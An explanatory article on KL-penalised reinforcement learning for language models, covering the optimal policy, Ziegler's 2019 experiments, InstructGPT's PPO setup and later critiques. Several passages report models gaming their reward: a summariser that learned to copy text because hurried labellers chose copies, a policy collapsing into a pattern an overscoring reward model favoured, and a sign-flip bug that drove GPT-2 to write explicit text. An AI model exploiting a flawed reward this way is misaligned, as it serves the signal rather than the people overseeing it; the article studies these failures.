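The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only policy that maximises the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof and traces the objective back to work on optimal control in 2005 and 2007.

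The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, three possible responses might have reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3, so that the reference model rarely writes the response with the highest reward. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.1, the products are 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201, and their sum, Z, is 1.346. Dividing the products by Z gives the best policy's probabilities, which are 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15.

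| Policy | First response (reward 0) | Second (reward 1) | Third (reward 3) | Average reward | KL in nats | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 at any β |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 2.84 | 0.86 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 3.00 | 4.61 | 2.54 |

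Halving β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the distance from the reference model by more than eight. Cutting β further, from 0.5 to 0.1, less than doubles the distance, because no policy over these three responses can be more than ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats, from the reference model. A policy that always writes the third response is at that maximum.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the optimum, R, the reward after the penalty, is equal for every response, so moving probability from one response to another gains nothing. At β = 1, the third response has a reward of 3 and a log-ratio of ln(0.149/0.01), or 2.70, which leaves 0.30. The first has a reward of 0 and a log-ratio of −0.30, which also leaves 0.30.

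Training is still necessary even when the formula is known. Z is a sum over every possible response, so it has far too many terms to compute. One can sample from π* without Z by drawing responses from the reference model and discarding most of the low-scoring ones, but this is slow when good responses are rare. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, about 99 in 100 draws are discarded.

Direct preference optimisation starts from the same formula. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The β log Z(x) term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the comparison loss can train the policy without a separate reward model.

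### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) corresponds to the likelihood, and the optimal policy is the posterior. The correspondence is literal when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. For example, if r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

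The three-response example fits this reading. Subtracting 3 from every reward doesn't change the final probabilities, because Z absorbs the shift. The rewards become −3, −2 and 0, and their exponentials are 0.05, 0.14 and 1, which can serve as likelihoods. Multiplying them by the prior gives 0.045, 0.012 and 0.010, and dividing by the total gives 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15, as before.

Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why training on the reward alone goes wrong. With β at zero, the objective is the average reward, and the best policy always writes the highest-scoring response. This collapse comes from the objective itself, so it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the algorithm explored every possible text. They concede that one might want only the single best output for translation or summarisation, but even there a full distribution is useful because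 it shows how uncertain the model is.

They also question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL term, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well, so the success comes from the matching. For this objective, the two views differ mostly in description, since both lead to the same optimal policy. The Bayesian view does distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one in training. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), develops the same idea and treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching. Neither view determines how large β should be, which the 2022 paper lists among its limitations.

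A positive β doesn't guarantee variety either. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimum gives some probability to everything the reference model could produce, and concludes that collapse is impossible. The proof is right, but the conclusion is too strong. In the example at β = 0.1, the second response keeps a probability of about 2 in 100 million, so sampling would almost never produce it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues the opposite, that the target itself tends to concentrate when the penalty is weak or the rewards are equal. Equal rewards don't produce an even spread because the formula gives responses with the same reward the same multiplier. If the reference model writes one of them nine times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too.

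The penalty can thus preserve variety only where the reference model has it, and its effect on success rates differs between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares the penalty, with values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, with a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training, using a small Qwen model. On PantryPlan, where the starting model's outputs were already varied, a β of 0.3 kept nearly all of the variety, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for replay. On MathIR, the same β lowered that success rate to 21%, compared with 82% for replay.

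### The best trade and the trade that PPO found

The artificial sentiment task had a known reward, so the team could estimate the highest reward a policy could get at each KL divergence from the reference model. They sampled many continuations from the reference model, weighted each by exp(r/β), and took the weighted average of the reward. Repeating this for a range of β gave the frontier of attainable reward against KL divergence.

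PPO fell well short of the frontier after 2 million episodes, the length of the main experiments, and much longer training closed most of the gap. A normal run therefore doesn't produce π*, and statements about the optimum describe what training moves toward as much as what it reaches. Policies further from the reference model kept scoring higher, but their text was less natural. The team couldn't estimate the frontier at those distances, because even a large sample from the reference model contains few of the continuations that the optimal policy favours. At 10 nats, the reference model produces them roughly once in e¹⁰, or 22,000, attempts.

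The frontier has a formula in one simple case, where the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalizing then shifts the whole score distribution up by 1/β, at a distance of 1/(2β²) nats. The best possible gain at a distance of k nats is therefore √(2k), which is 3.5 standard deviations at 6 nats and 4.5 at 10. Korbak and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Bai and colleagues, in which reward was roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence, as something the Bayesian view had yet to explain. The normal case produces the same relationship at the optimum, but it doesn't show why a policy that is still training should follow it.

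### Fixing β or fixing the distance

For summarization, the team fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Because the reward was rescaled to a variance of 1, a KL divergence of 10 nats produced a penalty of one standard deviation of the reward for news articles and about a third of that for Reddit posts.

For the book tasks they fixed the distance and let β vary. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. The targets were 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment, or about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. After measuring the current KL divergence, the program adjusted β with a simple controller:

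e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the policy is at 12 nats and the target is 10, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. The stronger penalty then moves the policy back toward the target. At 9 nats, e is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Because of the limit, β also rises by only 2% at 30 nats, so one odd batch can't change the penalty much. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double, which is a small part of a run of 2 million episodes, or about 1,950 batches of 1,024.

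The controller adjusts β during training, so β is no longer a fixed setting. This also removes the problem of the reward's arbitrary scale. The optimal policy depends only on r/β, so if every score doubled, the controller would have to double β to hold the same KL divergence, and the optimal policy would not change. The experimenter still has to choose the target KL, and the formula doesn't determine whether 6 nats is better than 10.

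Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the original code, gives a starting β of 0.15 and a target of 6 nats for both book tasks. It also shows how much the policy's KL divergence depends on details outside the objective. PyTorch's standard version of Adam (the rule that sets the size of each weight's step) made larger early updates than the TensorFlow version OpenAI had used. After two passes of training, the estimated KL divergence was about six times as large with the PyTorch version. In one sentiment run with the largest GPT-2 model, it reached 17.5 nats despite the controller.

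### What the labellers preferred

The method worked well on the book tasks. Three labellers judged each of 1,024 excerpts, and the majority preferred the policy trained on 5,000 choices to the original GPT-2 for 88% of excerpts on sentiment and 86% on descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices brought little or no improvement. The sentiment policy also beat one trained on the Amazon classifier in 77% of cases, which suggests that a few thousand human choices described "positive and happy" better than a ready-made review classifier did. Hugging Face later closely matched the original learning curves on these tasks.

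The main summarization models used 60,000 human choices. The table shows how often labellers preferred these models' summaries to the alternatives.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

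The 2019 summarization model learned to copy. It beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post. On Reddit posts, 71% of its sentences came straight from the source, and on news articles 98% did. It copied selectively. On news articles, it began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when those words were part of an uninformative opening. The original GPT-2 also tended to skip such openings, so this skill may not have come from the reward.

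Copying made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 6 on each for the original GPT-2. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, adds that labellers wanted to work quickly and could do so by picking whichever summary copied. The researchers thought the human-written summaries were better. The same pool of labellers supplied the training data and judged the results, so the high percentages show that the policy learned what these labellers chose, but they are much weaker evidence that the summaries were good.

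A rough calculation shows that the KL penalty could do little to prevent copying. Before training, about 3.7% of GPT-2's summary sentences on Reddit posts were copies, and 8.3% on news articles. A policy that copied every sentence, but otherwise chose among copied sentences as GPT-2 did, would have a KL divergence from GPT-2 of ln(1/0.037), or 3.3 nats, per sentence on Reddit and 2.5 nats on news. At the values of β that the team used, the penalty would be 0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations of reward per sentence, respectively. A modestly higher reward for copying would outweigh that. The penalty was small because copied sentences are fluent and on topic, and GPT-2 already produced them occasionally. A much larger β might have prevented the copying, but it would also have prevented most other changes.

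Hugging Face had trouble reproducing the summarization result. One run took almost four days, training was brittle, and although the reward rose, the policy failed differently from the original "smart copier". The copying result therefore has less independent support than the style results.

### A reversed sign

During the project, a code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this normally leads to gibberish, but the KL penalty also changed sign, and the policy kept writing natural language while optimising for negative sentiment. Their description is brief. Reversing each term of R once would have rewarded drift from π_ref, so the most likely explanation is that one flip reversed the whole of R and another reversed the penalty back. The policy would then have been maximising −r − β log(π/π_ref).

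Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative and never to choose them. With the sign reversed, the lowest-rated text earned the highest reward, and the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent.

The formula for the optimum predicts this kind of result. Suppose the three responses again have reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, but the third is now offensive, the rewards are 0, 1 and −3, and β is 0.5. With the correct sign, the optimal policy writes the offensive response about twice in 100,000 attempts. If the reward is reversed and the penalty is left intact, that rises to 82% of attempts. The penalty works the same way in both cases because it depends only on how probable a response was under the reference model. GPT-2 had learned from web pages and books and could write fluent explicit text,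 so the penalty did not prevent this result.

Despite the bug, the penalty kept the text coherent, which was its third purpose. But it did not protect against a reward that favored the wrong text, since the worst text was well within the range of ordinary English. The penalty may even have made the outcome worse. Without a working penalty, the policy would probably have drifted into harmless gibberish, but instead it produced what the team called "maximally bad output".

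The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. The labellers had been reading the samples throughout but could not stop the training. The team suggested giving every labeller a way to stop it, like the cord any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the assembly line.

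## InstructGPT in 2022: how PPO turns one score into token-by-token updates

The modified reward that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 is one number for a whole response, and the plain score-function estimator would give every token in the response the same multiplier. Their continuations were 24 tokens long, but InstructGPT's responses could run to 1,000. PPO computes a separate multiplier for each token. It then takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples, using an objective that stops improving once the policy has changed by more than a set limit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already used PPO this way to summarize Reddit posts, and InstructGPT inherited much of its setup.

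### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for reinforcement learning in general and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In such tasks, a learner observes a situation, called the state, and picks an action, which leads to a new state. In text generation, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Unlike a robot's movement, which can go wrong, appending a token always has the same result, so all the randomness after the prompt comes from the policy's own sampling.

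Ouyang and colleagues describe their setup as a bandit, a problem with one choice and one reward per round. That fits the reward model, which scores the whole response as a single action. PPO treats each token as a separate action, so it has to divide credit for that one score among hundreds of tokens.

Many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards, counting them for less than immediate ones, but neither OpenAI team did this. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a score 500 tokens away would count for less than 1% of its value, so training would do little to shape the beginning of a long answer.

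### What the four networks cost in memory

PPO keeps four networks in memory at once. The policy and the value model take far more memory per weight than the two frozen networks because they are being trained. For InstructGPT, OpenAI stored weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. A network in training also needs a more precise 4-byte copy of each weight, a gradient, and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. If, as is usual, the gradient takes 2 bytes and each average takes 4, the total is 16 bytes per weight.

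| Network | Bytes per weight | With a policy of 1.3 billion weights | With a policy of 175 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | 16 | 21 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 3 GB | 350 GB |
| Reward model (6 billion weights) | 2 | 12 GB | 12 GB |
| Value model (6 billion weights) | 16 | 96 GB | 96 GB |

These figures are rough and leave out the intermediate results that each network stores while it runs. Of the parts of PPO, people most want to remove the value model because it uses so much memory. With the smallest InstructGPT policy, the value model takes more than four times as much memory as the policy.

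OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward and value models for policies of every size. A value model as large as the biggest policy would have added about 2,700 GB of memory. Reward models of that size were also less stable to train, which made them poor starting points for a value model.

The value model can share a network with the policy. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used one network to produce both the token probabilities and the reward predictions. Stiennon and colleagues used two networks, because early updates to the value predictions could damage the language skills the policy had learned in pre-training. In a direct comparison, the policy with a separate value model reached a clearly higher reward, though the second network took more memory.

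### From one score to a reward for every token

An update to InstructGPT starts with 512 prompts and a sampled response to each. The reward model outputs a number at every position in the text, but its training used only the number at the end, so the program takes the score from the last token.

At every token, the program charges the policy β times that token's log-ratio. At the last token it also adds the score.

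Suppose a response has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. The policy was about 22% likelier than the reference model to write the first token, 65% likelier to write the second, and 10% less likely to write the third. If β is 0.1 and the response scores 1, the rewards are

R₁ = −0.1 × 0.2 = −0.02

R₂ = −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05

R₃ = −0.1 × (−0.1) + 1 = 1.01

The per-token rewards add up to 0.94. This equals the modified reward of 2019 for this response, which is a score of 1 minus 0.1 times the total log-ratio of 0.6. Splitting the penalty therefore doesn't change the objective. It helps by applying each part of the penalty to the token that caused it, so no token is penalized for earlier drift. The score still arrives all at once at the end.

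### How the value model divides the credit

V(sₜ) is the value model's prediction of the reward still to come, where sₜ is the text before token t. Suppose it is 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.8 before the third. The response ends after the third token, so no reward remains and the prediction there is 0.

Each new token changes the outlook, and the change measures how good the token was:

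δₜ = Rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is the temporal-difference error. It compares the reward at a token plus the new prediction with the old prediction. For the three tokens it is

δ₁ = −0.02 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.08

δ₂ = −0.05 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.15

δ₃ = 1.01 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.21

One could use these numbers directly as the multipliers, but they are only as good as the value model's predictions. Generalised advantage estimation, which comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds in the later errors with shrinking weights:

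Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better things turned out than the value model expected before the token. (The full formula also includes the discount, which is 1 here.) The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Stiennon and colleagues set it to 0.95. It is easiest to work backwards from the end:

A₃ = 0.21

A₂ = 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 0.35

A₁ = 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.41

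| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Prediction before the token | Temporal-difference error | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Third | −0.1 | 1.01 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, so the advantage is the reward that followed minus the prediction before the token. The value model is then only a baseline that varies by position. Bad predictions add no bias, but the advantage includes all the noise from later tokens. At λ = 0, the advantage is just the temporal-difference error, which has little noise but includes the value model's mistakes.

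In the earlier 100-token example, only the first token affected the reward. A perfect value model would predict 0.5 at the start, change to 1 or 0 once the first token was known, and stay there. The first token would then have an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5 and all the others exactly 0, so the noise would disappear at any λ.

If the value model has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 everywhere, the only temporal-difference error comes at the last token, when the reward arrives. At λ = 0.95, the last token gets all of that error and the first token gets 0.95⁹⁹ of it, or 0.6%. The one token that mattered gets almost no credit, whereas with λ = 1 it would at least get as much as the others.

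A surprise at the end of a response has half its weight about 14 tokens earlier and 1% of it about 90 tokens earlier. In a summary of at most 48 tokens, as in the 2020 work, some of the final score still reaches the first token directly. In an answer of several hundred tokens, the credit for a good opening depends almost entirely on the value model having learned to predict a higher score after a good opening.

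The value model learns from the same samples. Its loss is the squared difference between its predictions and the reward that followed. In the example, the reward still to come, measured before each token, was 0.94, 0.96 and 1.01, so training would raise all three predictions. The value model starts from the weights of the reward model, which can already score finished responses but has not been trained on unfinished ones. In 2024, Hugging Face and academic partners published a second reproduction of OpenAI's work, covering the 2020 summarisation experiments, and printed a reward model's output at each token of one summary. The scores began around −5, fell to −7 in the middle, and reached 0.65 only at the end-of-text token. A value model that starts with predictions like these would need its estimates for partial text corrected substantially during training.

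### Several steps from one batch

The advantages replace the reward in the score-function estimator, so each token's advantage multiplies the gradient of that token's log-probability. The optimizer then takes one gradient step. Sampling is slow because the policy has to run once for every token, so using a batch of responses for only one step seems wasteful. But after that step, the samples are out of date because they came from a policy with slightly different weights.

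PPO corrects for this with a ratio ρ, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. The quantity to maximise is then ρ × A, averaged over the tokens in the batch. At the first step, ρ is 1 for every token, so the gradient of ρ × A equals the ordinary estimate. At later steps, ρ adjusts for the change in the token's probability.

This still rewards going too far. If the advantage is positive, ρ × A keeps growing as ρ grows, so repeated steps would make the token ever likelier on the strength of one sample. Schulman and colleagues report that reusing samples without a limit often leads to destructively large updates. Their remedy is the clipped objective:

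L = average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. InstructGPT set ε to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

For example, a token that had probability 0.30 when the policy sampled it could have an advantage of 0.41, like the first token above, or −0.41.

| Probability now | Ratio ρ | Objective if A = 0.41 | Gradient pushes the token | Objective if A = −0.41 | Gradient pushes the token |
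| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.29 | Up | −0.33 | Nowhere |
| 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.37 | Up | −0.37 | Down |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.41 | Up | −0.41 | Down |
| 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.45 | Up | −0.45 | Down |
| 0.39 | 1.3 | 0.49 | Nowhere | −0.53 | Down |

The objective stops rising once the token's probability reaches 0.36 if the advantage is positive, or falls to 0.24 if the advantage is negative. Beyond that point, the token contributes no further gradient.

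The minimum in the formula matters when a token has moved the wrong way. All tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens could push this one down to 0.21 even though its advantage is positive. With clipping alone, the objective would be flat there, and this token would contribute no gradient to reverse the move. The minimum selects the unclipped value instead, so the gradient pushes the token back up.

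When a token is clipped, it stops contributing to the gradient, but updates from other tokens can still push its ratio outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2. The limits are proportional, so a token with a probability of 0.001 reaches the upper limit at 0.0012, while a token that starts above 0.83 can never reach it because its probability can't exceed 1. The limits also apply to each token separately. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% likelier, no clipping occurs, but the whole response becomes 2.7 times as likely.

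Most of the direct evidence for clipping in the 2017 paper comes from seven simulated robot tasks. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version without any limit averaged −0.39 because it ended up far worse than random on one task. Those policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so the result is weak evidence for how tightly to clip a pretrained language model. Language model training has kept the 0.2 setting nonetheless. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation that takes less computation than trust region policy optimisation, an older method that sets an explicit limit on each update.

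At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over each batch of samples, while the InstructGPT team made one. They split each batch of 512 responses into eight groups of 64, took one step on each group, and then sampled a new batch. Every ratio is exactly 1 in the first step, so clipping can have an effect only in the other seven. The whole InstructGPT run used 256,000 responses, or 500 batches and 4,000 steps.

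### Clipping and the KL penalty

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, and people often confuse them, partly because the terms overlap. The 2017 paper tests a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping and also calls its coefficient β, but that penalty measures the distance from the policy before the latest update, not from a reference model.

| | Clipping | KL penalty in RLHF |
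| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares the policy with | The policy that sampled the current batch | The frozen reference model |
| Enters through | The objective for each gradient step | The reward for each token |
| Starts again from zero | With every new batch | Never |
| Changes which policy is best | No | Yes |
| Setting in InstructGPT | ε = 0.2 | β = 0.02 |

Clipping puts almost no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model over many batches. Suppose the reference model gives some token a probability of 0.01, and each batch raises it by 20%, the most that the clipped objective rewards. After 25 batches, the probability is 0.95. InstructGPT trained for 500 batches. The KL penalty does counteract this drift. By then the token's log-ratio is 4.6, and the penalty lowers the reward in proportion to it every time the policy writes the token.

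The KL penalty does little to keep a single update small. At a β of 0.02, a sudden jump of 5 nats lowers the reward by only 0.1 points. The penalty also comes too late to prevent the jump, because the program computes the log-ratios when the policy samples a batch and holds them fixed during the gradient steps that follow.

OpenAI chose the β of 0.02 by experiment. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with a β of 0 or 2, and the best values were between 0.01 and 0.02. In the 2020 work, β was 0.05, and the final summarisers ended 18 nats from the reference model at 1.3 billion parameters and 14 nats at 6.7 billion. Three of the smaller policies, which shared a starting point and a reward model, were trained with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 and finished 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats away, respectively. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the distance by five, close to the factor of four that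 the formula for normally distributed scores predicts at the optimum.

### Why InstructGPT also trained on ordinary text

PPO made the models more helpful and worse at some other things. After reinforcement learning, the largest model had lost ground on standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI called this an alignment tax. The remedy was to mix ordinary pre-training into PPO by adding a third term to the objective:

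J(π) + c × E[ log π(text) ]

The average is over documents from GPT-3's pre-training data, and the team set the coefficient c to 27.8. At each step, the program added the gradient from PPO to the gradient from predicting these documents, using eight pre-training examples for every sampled response. This doubled the training time. In the paper, "InstructGPT" refers to the models trained with this mix unless stated otherwise.

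The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with the pre-training mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
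| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to what it was, did not fully restore the lost scores and sharply reduced the reward. Ouyang and colleagues tested this simpler fix on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT as the reference model and no pre-training mix. They raised β as far as 2, a hundred times the usual value.

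The likely reason is that the penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and were mostly requests to write, answer or brainstorm something. If those prompts rarely include translation from French to English, the policy can lose the ability to translate with almost no increase in the penalty. Pre-training documents are far more varied, so predicting them exposes losses of ability that the penalty misses. A small KL divergence is therefore evidence that a model has changed little on the prompts used to measure it, but much weaker evidence that it has changed little on others.

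### What people preferred

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. These percentages reflect the supervised stage as well as PPO. A comparison with the supervised model better measures the contribution of the reward model and PPO, and InstructGPT won 73% of those comparisons. Adding the pre-training mix made little difference to labellers' preferences.

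The prompts favoured InstructGPT somewhat, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. But the results were similar on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. People who had supplied none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks that should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but showed no clear improvement on tests of bias.

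PPO also passed the labellers' preferences on to the model. Their instructions had encouraged them to reward humility about what one can know. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging. A KL penalty would do little to discourage hedging, since hedged sentences are ordinary English.

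Ziegler's summarisers learned to copy in 2019 because labellers chose copies. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues kept PPO and the KL penalty but gave labellers detailed instructions, a chat room for questions and regular feedback, until labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Their 6.7-billion-parameter policy copied slightly less than the supervised model it started from. About 46% of its word pairs followed the original post, compared with 49% for the supervised model. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after an adjustment for length. The models were also larger than in 2019, so better labels may not explain the whole change.

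The computing cost was modest next to pre-training. Training the largest InstructGPT with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of what GPT-3 had needed.

### What PPO turned out to be sensitive to

PPO became known as hard to run, and InstructGPT's experiments partly explain why. Without the pre-training mix, every run of the two smaller models with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. The team had tested rates from about a third of that to three times as high. Outside OpenAI, the main evidence on how hard PPO is to run dates from 2023 and 2024 and covers models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by later standards.

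Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, trained a Chinese-language assistant with a basic version of PPO. The training loss stabilized and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The policy had fallen into a fixed pattern that the reward model scored too highly. The loss and reward curves did not reveal this problem, but the responses had become longer and the policy was assigning higher probability to each token it generated. The team recommends tracking response length and these probabilities, along with the KL divergence from the reference model.

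They then tested the remedies one by one. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, which had helped in other areas of reinforcement learning, made no difference. Limiting extreme rewards and advantages helped, although some settings seemed only to delay the collapse. Of the methods for restraining the policy, only a penalty on entropy or on KL divergence kept training stable for long. This fits the distinction described above, because a limit that resets with every batch can't stop the policy from drifting slowly over many batches.

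The reward model's accuracy after 200 training steps was about the same as after a full pass through the data, yet PPO worked poorly when Zheng and colleagues started from the 200-step version. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons evidently doesn't measure everything PPO depends on.

Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction lists more than 20 implementation details, and several show how a seemingly harmless choice can break the calculations above. One example is dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time. The team turned dropout off because otherwise the ratios are not 1 at the first step, and the KL penalty applies to drift that hasn't happened.

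If the policy hits the length limit before writing an end-of-text token, the reward model's score is meaningless because it never trained on unfinished responses. The program gives such responses a fixed score of −1, which also teaches the policy to finish within the limit. In supervised training, programmers often use the end-of-text token as padding to make all texts in a batch the same length. If they then set the loss to ignore that token, the model never learns to stop.

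These are sound reasons, but the team reports a direct comparison for only one detail of its PPO code, rescaling the rewards within each batch to a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling led to shorter summaries that won less often. It made little difference among summaries of similar length, so it lowered the win rate mostly by making summaries shorter.

With all the details in place, PPO was less fragile than its reputation suggests. The team used the same learning rate for every model and every stage, and larger models did better. GPT-3.5 judged the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries better than human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

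The smallest model was the exception. Two of its four runs ended about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model, although they differed from the others only in their random seed. They wrote summaries without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", and GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Both runs still finished with a higher penalised reward, the quantity PPO maximises, than the others, even though the penalty for 85 nats was 4.25 points at a β of 0.05. The problem was more likely the reward model, which at this size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance. The two larger reward models agreed on 73% and 77%.

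## Leave-one-out and group baselines: how much of PPO text generation needs

PPO uses a value model and clipping to cope with noise. Both come from work on robots and games, where a policy starts from random weights. In RLHF the policy starts as a model that already writes well, so the noise might be mild enough for a simpler method.

### The 2024 case against PPO

In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued that text generation does not need many parts of PPO. They measured how a fine-tuned Llama-7B distributes probability over its 32,000-token vocabulary. After the first token of a response, about 60% of the probability was on the most likely token, and more than 90% was on the top 16. They reasoned that with so few likely options at each step, large and erratic gradients should be rare.

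They then weakened PPO's noise controls and measured the reward. Reward was highest at λ = 1, where the value model is only a baseline, and fell steadily as λ was lowered to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

Each result has another possible explanation. A lower λ would also hurt performance if the value model predicted poorly. The team took only two gradient steps per batch, and clipping could affect only one of them, compared with seven in InstructGPT.

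The concentration of probability also removes less noise than one might think. The average squared length of ∇ log P, taken with respect to a token's logits, is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. That is 0.5 for a coin flip and almost 1 for a choice among 32,000 equally likely tokens. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.6 on average, the squared length averages at least 0.4, so the noise per token is not far below that of the coin flips in the 100-token example.

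A simpler reason for the mild noise is that the responses were short and the batches were large. The Llama runs used 2,048 responses per batch, and the model trained with REINFORCE averaged 47 tokens per response. If we repeat the calculation from the 100-token example with these numbers, the noise would be about 15% of the signal.

Ahmadian and colleagues also objected to treating each token as an action. They treated the whole response as one action with one reward, so they did not need a value model to predict the value of partial text.

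### Two baselines from the same four rewards

Without a value model, the simplest baseline is a running average of all rewards so far, but this doesn't account for some prompts being easier than others. Sampling several responses to the same prompt solves that problem, because each response's reward can be compared with the rewards of the others.

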